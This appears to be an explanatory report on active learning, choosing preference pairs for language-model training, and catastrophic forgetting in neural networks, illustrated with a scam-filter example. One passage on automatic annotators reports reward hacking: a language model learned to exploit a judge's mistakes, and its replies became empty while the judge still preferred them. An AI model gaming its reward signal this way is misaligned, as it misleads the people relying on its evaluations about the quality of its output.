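- random labelling: dν/ε²
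- active learning: dν²/ε²

If d is 10, ν is 5% and ε is 1%, these bounds give 5,000 labels for passive learning and 250 for active learning, a factor of 20. If ν is 20%, they give 20,000 and 4,000, a factor of only 5. These figures leave out the constants, so they are useful for comparison but not for budgeting. Halving ε quadruples both numbers, so when noise dominates, the saving is a fixed factor and no longer exponential.

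Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that no active learner can avoid needing many labels in the worst case. In their construction, most of the data have an obvious label, and the rest have labels only slightly more predictable than a coin toss. Active learning saves labels by skipping the obvious examples, but it still needs many for the others, just as detecting a slightly biased coin takes many tosses. The savings shrink as the share of hard examples grows.

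For almost twenty years, the general guarantees for noisy data also included a factor of θ, or something similar, in the number of labels an active learner needs, so it was unclear whether problems with a large θ benefited at all. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke removed that factor from the leading term, which dominates when the company wants to get very close to the best achievable error. Active learning therefore reduces the labels needed in the noisy case for every class of classifiers, by a factor proportional to ν. This doesn't contradict the interval example, where the labels are perfect and the learner needs them mainly to find the first scam.

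Active learning may also save labels only late in training. Dasgupta's survey describes a simulation with ten features in which the best separator had 5% error. The active learner did as well with 50 labels as ordinary training did with about 500, but it had no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. The simulation also favored the active learner, because it set the limits for discarding candidate classifiers using the best classifier's error, which a real learner wouldn't know.

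### How chosen examples can mislead the learner

Uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples closest to the current decision boundary, can settle on the wrong classifier however many labels it collects. This happens because of sampling bias, meaning that the labelled examples no longer represent the data. In *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) show this with four groups of examples along a line, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The learner again has to choose a single threshold.

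The following labels, with adverts sorted by promised return, reproduce their figures:

| Group | Share of adverts | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1, lowest returns | 45% | honest |
| 2 | 5% | scam |
| 3 | 5% | lower half honest, upper half scam |
| 4, highest returns | 45% | scam |

The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It misclassifies only the honest half of group 3, for an error of 2.5%. But ten random starting labels have a 60% chance of missing group 2. If they do, and the first boundary falls in group 3, every later query falls there too. The learner then settles on a threshold in the middle of group 3, which classifies that group correctly but misclassifies all of group 2, for an error of 5%. The learner can't detect this error from its labelled examples, because the threshold classifies all of them correctly.

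A² avoids this problem because it keeps all the plausible thresholds, not just the current best one. At the start, these include thresholds on both sides of group 2, so the group lies inside the region of disagreement and A² samples points from it to label.

Dasgupta and Hsu's solution arranges the data in a tree of clusters and requests labels for random examples within each cluster. The learner splits clusters with mixed labels and requests fewer labels in those that look pure. Because the choice within each cluster is random, the learner can estimate its error there without bias. It can still waste labels, because it samples a cluster that is 50% impure ten times as often as one that is 5% impure, even if splitting the more impure cluster never produces purer ones.

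### Importance weighting and its price

Importance weighting corrects the bias by choosing examples with known probabilities. Beygelzimer and colleagues give each arriving example a probability p of having its label bought, and if the learner buys the label, the example counts 1/p times in training. An advert with a probability of 0.1 counts ten times, standing in for the nine similar adverts that the learner skipped on average. The estimated error of a classifier h after T examples is

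L(h) = (1/T) · Σ (Q/p) · loss(h)

where Q is 1 if the learner bought the label and 0 if it didn't. Since Q equals 1 with probability p, the average of Q/p is exactly 1, and the estimate is right on average even though the learner favours some examples. If p never falls below a fixed minimum, the method eventually converges on the best classifier in the class.

The drawback is higher variance. When p is 0.1, an example counts ten times or not at all, so its weight has a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the filter is wrong about 20 of 1,000 adverts and the company checks each advert with probability 0.1. On average it finds two errors and estimates the total correctly at 20, but there is a 12% chance that it finds none and estimates zero. Under Beygelzimer and colleagues' guarantee, the method may in the worst case need up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary training, where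 p is the minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.1, the limit is 200 times as many.

To control the variance, they set p to the largest difference in loss between any two remaining candidates on that example. Only examples where the candidates nearly agree then get large weights, so a weighted label can't change the comparison between them much. They also tested a version that needed less computation, with ten decision trees as the candidates and a minimum p of 0.1. On five benchmark data sets, it requested between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error ranged from 3.1 percentage points below that of a model trained on all the labels to 0.8 points above it.

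The scam filter's labelling budget would require much smaller probabilities of selection. If 100 labels a week go to randomly chosen adverts, as in the earlier rental scam example, each labelled advert has a weight of 10,000. The filter passes 2,000 rental scams a week, and the weekly estimate of that number would be right on average, but it would usually be zero and otherwise at least 10,000. After a year, the company would have found about ten of these scams through labelling, and the average of the weekly estimates would typically be within a third of the true number, provided the scammers hadn't changed their methods.

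## Does active learning beat random selection in practice?

In controlled comparisons, active learning usually does little or no better than random selection. Larger savings do occur, but the studies that report them often also change something else, such as label quality.

Most comparisons are simulations. Researchers take a labeled data set, hide the labels, and reveal each label only when the query strategy selects that example. They compare the resulting model with the random baseline, a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

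### The largest benchmark

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such comparison in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*. They combined 92 data sets with 28 implementations of query strategies, six batch sizes from 1 to 100, and three kinds of model. They split each data set into training and test data in five ways, and tried 20 sets of starting labels for each split. Running the resulting 4,636,800 settings took about 3.6 million processor hours. The data sets had at most 20,000 examples and the models were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

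Margin sampling, which compares only the two most likely classes, ranked first, and its versions were the only strategies to beat random selection overall. Least confidence, entropy and one form of query by committee were close behind. On most data sets, the strategies differed by less than 1 percent.

Margin, least confidence and entropy sampling select the same examples when there are only two classes, so margin sampling's lead must come from data sets with more classes, or from details of the code. A company that sorts adverts into "scam" and "honest" has no reason to prefer margin sampling to the other two.

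No strategy did well on all 92 data sets, and some of the worst overall did very well on a few. Core-set selection, for example, did much better on data where the classes alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Uncertainty sampling can get stuck on such data.

Batch size also changed the ranking of the strategies, and so did the single number used to summarise each run, such as the final score or the average over all rounds. The choice of model affected the ranking less.

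The implementation sometimes mattered more than the strategy. Results from two implementations of QUIRE, a complex strategy, had a correlation of only 44.5%. Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance, since even two implementations of random selection had a correlation of only 78.5%.

Gonsior and colleagues also drew random subsets of their settings and checked whether each subset ranked the strategies in the same order as the full grid. The rankings often disagreed when a subset had fewer than about 2,000 settings. With about 4,000 or more, they nearly always had a correlation of at least 80% with the full ranking.

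This probably explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. In 2013, Evans and colleagues found that random selection beat most strategies in 89% of their experiments on four data sets. In 2018, Yang and Loog tested logistic regression on 47 data sets and found that active learning had no consistent advantage over random selection. In 2022, Bahri and colleagues strongly recommended margin sampling after testing 16 strategies on 69 data sets. In 2023, Lu and colleagues repeated a 2021 comparison of 19 strategies by Zhan and colleagues and got substantially different results, with more than half of the strategies showing no significant advantage over random selection.

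### Why the savings disappear

A model trained on very few labels can't reliably identify which examples would be most useful to label next. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026), a review of 164 studies on wildlife recordings and camera-trap photographs, notes that early selections can be poor for this reason.

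Gonsior and colleagues found that the choice of starting examples hardly mattered, but they didn't vary the number. Every run began with one labelled example of each class, which is easy to arrange in a simulation because the researcher already has the labels. For the scam filter, though, finding the first scam by random selection would use about a fifth of the weekly budget.

Large batches are another common cause. McEwen and colleagues report that performance generally falls as batches grow. Large batches can contain near-duplicates, and the model can't use the first labels in a batch to choose the later examples. Wildlife studies usually label 20 to 100 examples per round, though one used 1,712, and some studies in other fields have used batches of 100,000 or more. The scam filter's weekly batch of 500 is much larger than any in Gonsior and colleagues' grid. The company could split it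 into five daily batches of 100 and retrain the filter each night.

Some reported savings are large only because the study didn't compare active learning with random selection. McEwen and colleagues found that wildlife studies often report how much labelling they avoided without making this comparison. A study might find that 20% of the labels, chosen by active learning, give almost the same accuracy as all of them. If a random 20% would do as well, the data set had more labels than the model needed, and active learning had no advantage over random selection.

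Simulations also treat all labels as equally time-consuming, but query strategies tend to pick ambiguous examples, which take longer to judge. An ecologist can confirm a clear bird call in seconds but may need much longer for a faint one. If active learning reduces the number of labels by 40% but each takes twice as long, total labelling time rises by 20%.

Testing reduces the saving further. Actively selected examples are a biased sample, so the project needs a separate random sample to test the model. With random selection, the same labelled examples can be used for training and testing, since a developer can train on some, test on the rest and then swap them. If active learning needs 500 training labels instead of 1,000, but also needs 300 random ones for testing, it saves 200 labels, not 500.

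Pretraining can shrink the saving too, because a pretrained model learns a new task from few examples however the developer picks them. If pretraining reduces the labels needed from 1,000 to 200, a selection strategy that halves the number saves 100 labels instead of 500. But pretraining may also make the strategy work better. McEwen and colleagues cite experiments by Tamkin and colleagues in which active learning needed up to five times fewer labels with pretrained models than with models trained from scratch. A good pretrained representation groups similar examples, which makes it easier to see which kinds have no labels yet.

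### What practitioners report

Companies rarely publish the results of using active learning, so Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 144 people who work on language technology completed the survey. Of these, 63 had used active learning, and respondents described 33 projects since 2020 in which people supplied the labels.

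Most of the projects used uncertainty sampling, despite decades of research on alternatives, and usually combined it with a small language model such as BERT. Only two projects used a model with a billion or more parameters. In 39% of the projects, the team stopped labelling when the budget ran out, while only 12% used an algorithm to decide when to stop.

The respondents considered 91% of the projects successful and said active learning had been effective in 67%. Of the 33 respondents, 28 would use it again. These are opinions, though, and probably few of the projects had a random baseline. Without one, a team that labels 2,000 chosen examples and gets a good classifier can't tell how well the classifier would have done with 2,000 random ones.

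People who had dealt with a shortage of labels in other ways gave these reasons for not using active learning:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Not enough expertise | 49% |
| Expected effort of setting it up | 37% |
| No suitable annotation tool, or none they knew of | 32% |
| Had never heard of it | 25% |
| Worry about sampling bias | 18% |
| Doubt that it works | 14% |
| Hard to estimate the benefit in advance | 12% |

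Practical obstacles discouraged far more people than doubts about the method. Waiting time seems to be a smaller obstacle than researchers assume. Gonsior and colleagues excluded any strategy that took more than five minutes per round, but more than half of the survey's respondents would accept a wait of a day. Slower strategies may therefore be more practical than benchmarks suggest.

The survey can't show how common active learning is. To get enough answers, Romberg and colleagues emailed 601 people who had published on active learning, and Europeans and academics made up a large share of respondents. People who had tried active learning and given it up may also have been less likely to respond. The share of respondents who had used active learning rose from 20% in a similar 2009 survey to 44% in this one, but the difference could reflect who answered.

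### Choosing which replies to compare

In preference labelling, an annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply. They then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

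An active learner can choose which pairs of replies to have labelled, and two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether this helps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models from 12 families answer each of about 60,000 prompts. A committee of small networks estimated the quality of every reply and its own uncertainty, and a selection rule picked two replies per prompt. A large language model labelled each pair by scoring both replies for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The researchers then used the pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model and, separately, to train a reward model.

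The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1. The fine-tuning column is an average over four benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise any difference below 0.008 in that column or below 0.02 in the last column.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two replies | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
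| DTS | two replies that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | a strong reply and its closest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | one reply that could be the best, one that could be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | replies from one large and one small model, with no annotation | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are meant to select pairs of replies with large gaps in quality. With 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs, they produced better fine-tuned models than random selection did with 60,000, which is the basis for the study's figure of one-sixth. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the score from the full original data set, so the reduction in labelling was much smaller for them. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection in fine-tuning came from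 AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark meant to reflect human preferences between replies.

The three older active learning rules all did worse than random selection in fine-tuning. DeltaQwen, which involves no active learning, did best. It always pairs a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's reply is better. This suggests the benefit comes mainly from the quality gap between replies, not from asking about what the model is unsure of. But DeltaQwen trained a poor reward model, and it lost much of its advantage when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two similar training methods. Its pairs always come from the same two models, so they are less varied.

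In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection while the language model was still training. At each step, the model wrote several replies to each prompt, an automatic judge labelled the selected pairs of replies, and the model trained on them before writing new ones. The active rule first chose the prompts where the model was most uncertain, then the pairs whose quality differed most by the model's own estimate. They used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and several different judges.

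They found no consistent gain. When GPT-5-mini judged how harmless the replies were, the judge preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's in these shares of comparisons:

| Model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

In these runs, active selection preserved the models' general benchmark scores slightly better than random selection. It helped most with Gemma-2B and two weaker judges. With one of them, random selection lowered the model's scores by an average of 9.6 percentage points, whereas active selection left them unchanged. That average comes from only three runs with a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which is about what you'd expect if scores had collapsed in one run and held steady in the other two.

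Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection, because the model had to generate and score many more replies. At $10 an hour for the processor, the extra time costs about 50 cents per cycle. That would be easy to justify if active selection saved expert labels, since the specialists' labels for the scam filter cost about $9 each. In these experiments, however, it didn't save any labels, and the labels came from automatic judges.

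### Why the two studies disagree

The biggest difference is probably the pool of candidate replies. Melikidze and colleagues could choose between replies from very weak and very strong models, so the replies could differ widely in quality. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, every reply came from the model under training, and its replies to the same prompt are probably closer in quality. DeltaQwen's results support this explanation, since pairing a large model with a small one was enough to get a large gain in DPO fine-tuning.

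The selection rule matters as well as the pool, because the older active rules lost to random selection even with 30 models to choose from. Both studies tested rules that select for quality gaps, but the two studies estimated quality differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained a separate committee on the labels collected so far and accounted for its uncertainty. Oh and colleagues used the language model's own implicit estimate, so their rule may have picked pairs that the model could already tell apart. Their rule also skipped prompts where the model was confident, which may have left some topics out of the model's training.

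The training method could explain the rest. Melikidze and colleagues finished collecting the pairs before they fine-tuned the model, while Oh and colleagues generated new replies throughout training. Random pairs of the model's latest replies already reflect what it currently does well or badly, so a selection rule can improve less on them. Neither study tested DRTS or DeltaUCB on replies from the model being trained, which is the obvious next experiment.

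The two studies largely agree about conventional active learning, though. In both studies' fine-tuning experiments, choosing comparisons that a model was uncertain about did no better than choosing at random, except that it prevented some collapses.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for nearly the opposite of large gaps. They use the standard model of preferences, in which the chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference in their rewards, r:

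P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Their aim is to learn which reply is better in every pair, including the close ones. They therefore select the pair with the highest value of

uncertainty about the difference − |estimated difference|

Suppose the learner estimates the difference between two replies as 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.2, give or take 1, for another. A rule based only on uncertainty would select the first pair, even though reply A is almost certainly better there, since the low end of the estimated range is 1. Zhao and Jun's rule scores the first pair −1 and the second 0.8, so it selects the second, where either reply could still be better.

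The saving can be large in theory. In one of their examples, each pair tests a separate feature, and all but one of the pairs have a clear winner. With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1 in the close pair, a rule based only on uncertainty needs on the order of 10,000 labels, while their rule needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also report better results than existing methods on real preference data.

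Part of the disagreement is about the goal. A reward model that has to rank two good replies needs data on replies of similar quality, while a language model may learn more from a clear contrast between good and bad. But in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, DeltaUCB, which selects pairs with a large gap in quality, also produced the best reward model. They didn't test Zhao and Jun's rule. The most similar method they tested, InfoMax, tends to favour close comparisons when uncertainty is equal, and its reward model was about as good as the one from random selection.

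### When a model supplies most of the labels

Automatic annotators are cheap, but a language model can learn to exploit their mistakes. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B's replies averaged 206 characters at the start, and by the end every reply in the sample was empty. The judge still preferred the empty replies to the starting model's replies more than 70% of the time.

One compromise is to let a model label most of the data and have people correct the labels that would most harm training. Wang, Lu and colleagues tried this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (May 2026) for reinforcement learning on maths problems, where a model writes several solutions and training rewards those with the correct answer. Without an answer key, training can treat the model's most common answer as correct. That worked at first, but errors then reinforced themselves and performance collapsed.

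Wang and colleagues measure the value of a correct label by how much it would change the training signal. Each solution gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If A is the list of advantages under the correct answer and Ã is the list under the most common answer, then

corrective gap = ‖A − Ã‖

Suppose a model solves a problem eight times, giving the answer 12 five times and 15 three times. If 12 is correct, the gap is 0 and a label changes nothing. If 15 is correct, the training process has been rewarding the wrong solutions, and the gap is 5.7. The gap would still be 5.7 if seven solutions gave 12 and one gave the correct answer, 15. Entropy would rank this second case much lower than the first, because the model's answers mostly agree. Entropy therefore overlooks confident mistakes, as uncertainty sampling did with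 the rental scams.

The corrective gap depends on the correct answer, so a learner can't calculate it before getting the label. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, uses two small classifiers. The first predicts which of the model's common answers are right, and CARE trains the model on the most reliable of these without requesting labels. For the remaining problems, the second classifier predicts the corrective gap. CARE requests labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and discards the others.

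The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks for models of three sizes. The middle four methods had correct answers for 20% of the training problems.

| Training answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% correct, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% correct, chosen by entropy | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
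| 20% correct, largest true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing by entropy again worked about as well as choosing at random. Neither did much better than using no correct answers at all, because the wrong answers in the other 80% still made the model worse. Even choosing by the true gap, which is only possible in a simulation, did worse than CARE.

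Much of CARE's advantage must therefore come from discarding unreliable answers rather than from its choice of labels. The other methods also did better when Wang and colleagues trained them only on the problems with correct answers. Selection still made some difference, since CARE's scores fell when the researchers replaced its second classifier with a random choice.

### Google's 500 labels

Google's process for labelling adverts sends confusing pairs from the border between the classes to experts. Krause and Chang compared this process with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They used two small versions of Google's Gemini model and measured each one's agreement with experts, again on the scale where 1 is complete agreement.

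| Task and model size | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier task, 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder task, 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder task, 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a lot, and the smaller one did about as well with a tiny fraction of the labels. Krause and Chang say that Google's production systems, which use larger models, have needed up to 10,000 times less data to reach the same or better quality, but they give no detailed results for those systems.

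The financial saving is probably much smaller than the reduction in labels. For the easier task, the experts also labelled about 250 adverts for testing, which brings the total to around 650. If two experts each spent five minutes on every advert at $111 an hour, that would cost about $12,000. If crowd workers earned $12 to $25 an hour and took a minute per advert, 100,000 labels would cost $20,000 to $42,000. On those assumptions, Google would save 40% to 70% of the labelling cost. It could also replace the labels much faster when a policy changed.

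The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from active learning, because three things changed at once. Experts replaced crowd workers, the share of policy-breaking adverts in the training data rose from about 5% to 40%, and the system chose which adverts to label. Krause and Chang say the method reliably beats crowd labels only when agreement among the experts is above 0.8.

A purely random baseline would probably do badly because clickbait is rare. A fairer test would give experts 400 adverts, half drawn at random from those the first model had flagged and half from the rest. That would provide expert labels and a better balance of classes without the search for confusing pairs, so any remaining advantage of Google's method would come from the search.

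## Why do neural networks forget when they are trained on new data?

However the company chooses its 500 adverts, training the filter on them can make it worse at what it already does well. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, and ordinary training on new examples does nothing to protect its answers to the old ones.

### Two tasks and two weights

A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show the problem:

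output = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

Both weights start at 1. Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with a target of 2, and the model already gets it right. Task B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with a target of 0, but the model outputs 1.

Training on task B lowers w₁ but doesn't change w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0. Training ends at the weights (0, 1), which give the right answer on B but reduce the answer on A from 2 to 1.

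The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (0, 2) solve both. It forgot because any weights with w₁ = 0 solve B, and training on B alone moved the weights to the nearest such point. Training on both examples together would have moved them to (0, 2).

A lack of capacity can also cause forgetting. If a third task required an output of 5 on the input (0, 1), no pair of weights would solve all three. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they trained small language models on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish alone. A model trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English when it was fine-tuned with a penalty for changing its old predictions. Another model, trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, had little spare capacity, so it could improve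 at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

### When one task harms another

Whether training on B harms A depends on the gradients of the two tasks' errors, g_A and g_B. For a small training step of size η on task B:

change in A's error ≈ −η · (g_A · g_B)

The product in brackets is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. If it's negative, the gradients conflict and A's error rises. If it's zero, the gradients are orthogonal and a small step on B leaves A's error almost unchanged. If it's positive, learning B also reduces A's error.

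In the two-weight model, A's gradient is zero at the start because the model makes no error on A, so the first tiny step of training on B does almost no harm. Once w₁ has fallen to 0.9, the gradients of half the squared error are (−0.1, −0.1) for A and (0.9, 0) for B. Their dot product is negative (−0.09), so further training on B increases the error on A.

If B's input were (1, −1) with a target of 2, the network would learn B without forgetting A. Training would raise w₁ and lower w₂ by the same amount, ending at (2, 0), so the answer on A would stay at 2 throughout.

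In larger networks, the overlap between internal representations of different examples plays a similar role. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) shows mathematically that, in a simple network that stores facts, each training step on a new fact moves the representation of an old one in proportion to how much the two inputs overlap. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews many early methods that reduced forgetting by reducing the overlap between representations. But networks with less overlap often generalised worse, presumably because overlap also lets a network apply what it learns from one example to similar ones.

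### The experiment with sums

McCloskey and Cohen made the problem widely known in 1989. They trained a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units on the 17 sums that include a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2.

*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that the network got only 57% of the old sums right after one pass through the new ones, and 30% after two. French reports that the score fell to 20% within five passes and to 1% after another five. By the fifteenth pass, the network couldn't answer any of the old sums.

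The way the network represented digits made this worse. Each digit switched on three neighbouring input units, and the codes for 1 and 2 shared two of those units. The inputs for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 were therefore almost identical, but they needed different answers.

People forget more slowly than neural networks in comparable experiments. French describes a study in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually.

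### Stability and plasticity

Plasticity is a network's capacity to learn new things, and stability is its capacity to keep old abilities. Increasing one can reduce the other. In the two-weight model, freezing both weights would fully preserve performance on task A but make task B impossible to learn, while unrestricted training on B harms performance on A.

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between learning new data and retaining old behaviour is unavoidable. Marek and colleagues argue that a model can avoid it if the model has spare capacity and its training includes some signal to preserve old behaviour. In one of their comparisons, a model trained with a method that restricts how its weights can change learned less and forgot more than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

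Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, found more support for a trade-off. Across ten language models, the training methods that best preserved internal representations of old tasks tended to improve representations of new tasks least, with an average correlation of −0.74. But both measures include the score immediately after training on a task, which by itself produces some negative correlation.

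A network can also gradually lose its plasticity, which is its ability to learn new tasks. This is different from forgetting, which affects earlier tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks didn't get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

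In a second experiment, the researchers added new classes of images five at a time and kept training on all the old ones, so that forgetting couldn't explain the result. At first, the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. In common types of network, a unit that outputs zero for every example also gets a gradient of zero, so ordinary training can't revive it. Dohare and colleagues avoided this problem by occasionally resetting a few of the least-used units, which shows that the problem isn't inherent in neural networks.

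It's hard to say how soon this would affect the scam filter. At one update a week, 2,000 updates would take 38 years, but in the second experiment the decline began after new classes had been added eight times.

### Three kinds of continual learning

How much a network forgets also depends on what it must do when tested. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. Suppose a model first learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses.

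- In task-incremental learning, the model always knows which task it faces. With a picture of a cat, it only has to choose between "cat" and "dog".
- In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change. The model might learn to tell cats from dogs in daylight photographs, and later in night-time ones.
- In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers grows. The model has to choose among all four animals, so it must be able to tell a cat from a cow.

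The researchers tested all three settings on handwritten digits, which the network learned two at a time, and on small photographs in 100 classes, which it learned ten classes at a time. The table shows the network's final accuracy on everything it had learned when no method was used to prevent forgetting, alongside the accuracy of a network trained on all the data together.

| Setting | Digits, in sequence | Digits, all together | Photographs, in sequence | Photographs, all together |
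|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 78.8% |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1% | 98.6% | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Class-incremental | 19.9% | 98.2% | 7.7% | 49.8% |

In the class-incremental setting, 19.9% is almost exactly what a network would score if it recognised only the last two of the ten digits it had learned. While it trains on 2s and 3s, for example, the right answer is never 0 or 1, so training lowers the outputs for 0 and 1 on every image.

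A network that learns to tell 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3 may still confuse 1 with 2, even if it keeps the old skill, because it never trained on those two digits together. In the task-incremental setting, it never has to make that comparison, and a developer could eliminate forgetting by training a separate network for each task.

The scam filter's problem is mostly domain-incremental, since the adverts change but the labels are still "scam" and "honest". If the company later added "rental scam" as a separate label, the problem would become partly class-incremental.

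### Measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting, researchers test the model on every task so far each time it finishes training on a new one. In the formulas below, a(t, i) is the accuracy on task i after training on task t, and T is the number of tasks:

average accuracy = (1/T) · Σ a(T, i), over all tasks

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [a(T, i) − a(i, i)], over all tasks except the last

Average accuracy describes how good the final model is. Backward transfer compares each task's final score with its score just after the model learned it, so a negative number means forgetting. Here is an invented example in which the filter learns about three kinds of scam in turn:

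| After training on | Lottery scams | Investment scams | Rental scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery scams | 95% | – | – |
| Investment scams | 80% | 92% | – |
| Rental scams | 60% | 85% | 90% |

The average accuracy is (60 + 85 + 90)/3 = 78.3%. Accuracy on lottery scams fell by 35 points and on investment scams by 7, so backward transfer is (−35 − 7)/2 = −21 points.

Backward transfer can be misleading by itself. A filter that learned nothing and scored 50% on every test would have a backward transfer of zero, the same as a filter that learned every task and forgot nothing.

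### Lost knowledge or lost access?

Accuracy also can't show whether a network has lost its knowledge or only the ability to use it. Hetherington and Seidenberg raised this question in 1989, when they repeated the experiment with sums. After the network had forgotten the sums with a 1, they retrained it on those sums mixed with new ones that included a 3. Its score on the forgotten sums rose from 12.5% to 97.5% in five passes. The network learned the new sums about as fast over those passes, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the old knowledge had survived. The old sums had a clear advantage only when the researchers compared the first 25 passes.

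In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a language model facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. During those steps, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions.

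The researchers then briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so any correct answers had to come from earlier training. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting because the model still contained the facts but no longer used them to answer the old questions.

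Palit and colleagues found that recall can sometimes recover without retraining on old facts. Their model first learned about two groups of fictional people, whose home towns and other details came from two separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on facts about new people whose details all came from the second list. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and then slowly declined.

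Their explanation is that training first pushed the representations of all the facts, old and new, towards answers on the second list. This hid the old facts but left most of the differences between them intact. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared push got in the way, and training partly reversed it. Smaller changes to the representations of individual facts kept accumulating and caused the slow decline.

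In OLMo 2 1B, an existing language model, recall of real facts the model already knew recovered in the same way when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were about real products and their makers. Even then, removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored recall of most of those old facts, so the model had not lost them. However, Palit and colleagues tested only one existing model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

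Hidden knowledge can still disappear if training goes on long enough. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before the 100th step, it had almost stopped writing French. When the researchers reintroduced French around this point, the model recovered it immediately. When they reintroduced it later, after the model's internal representation of French had begun to degrade, the model relearned it much less well.

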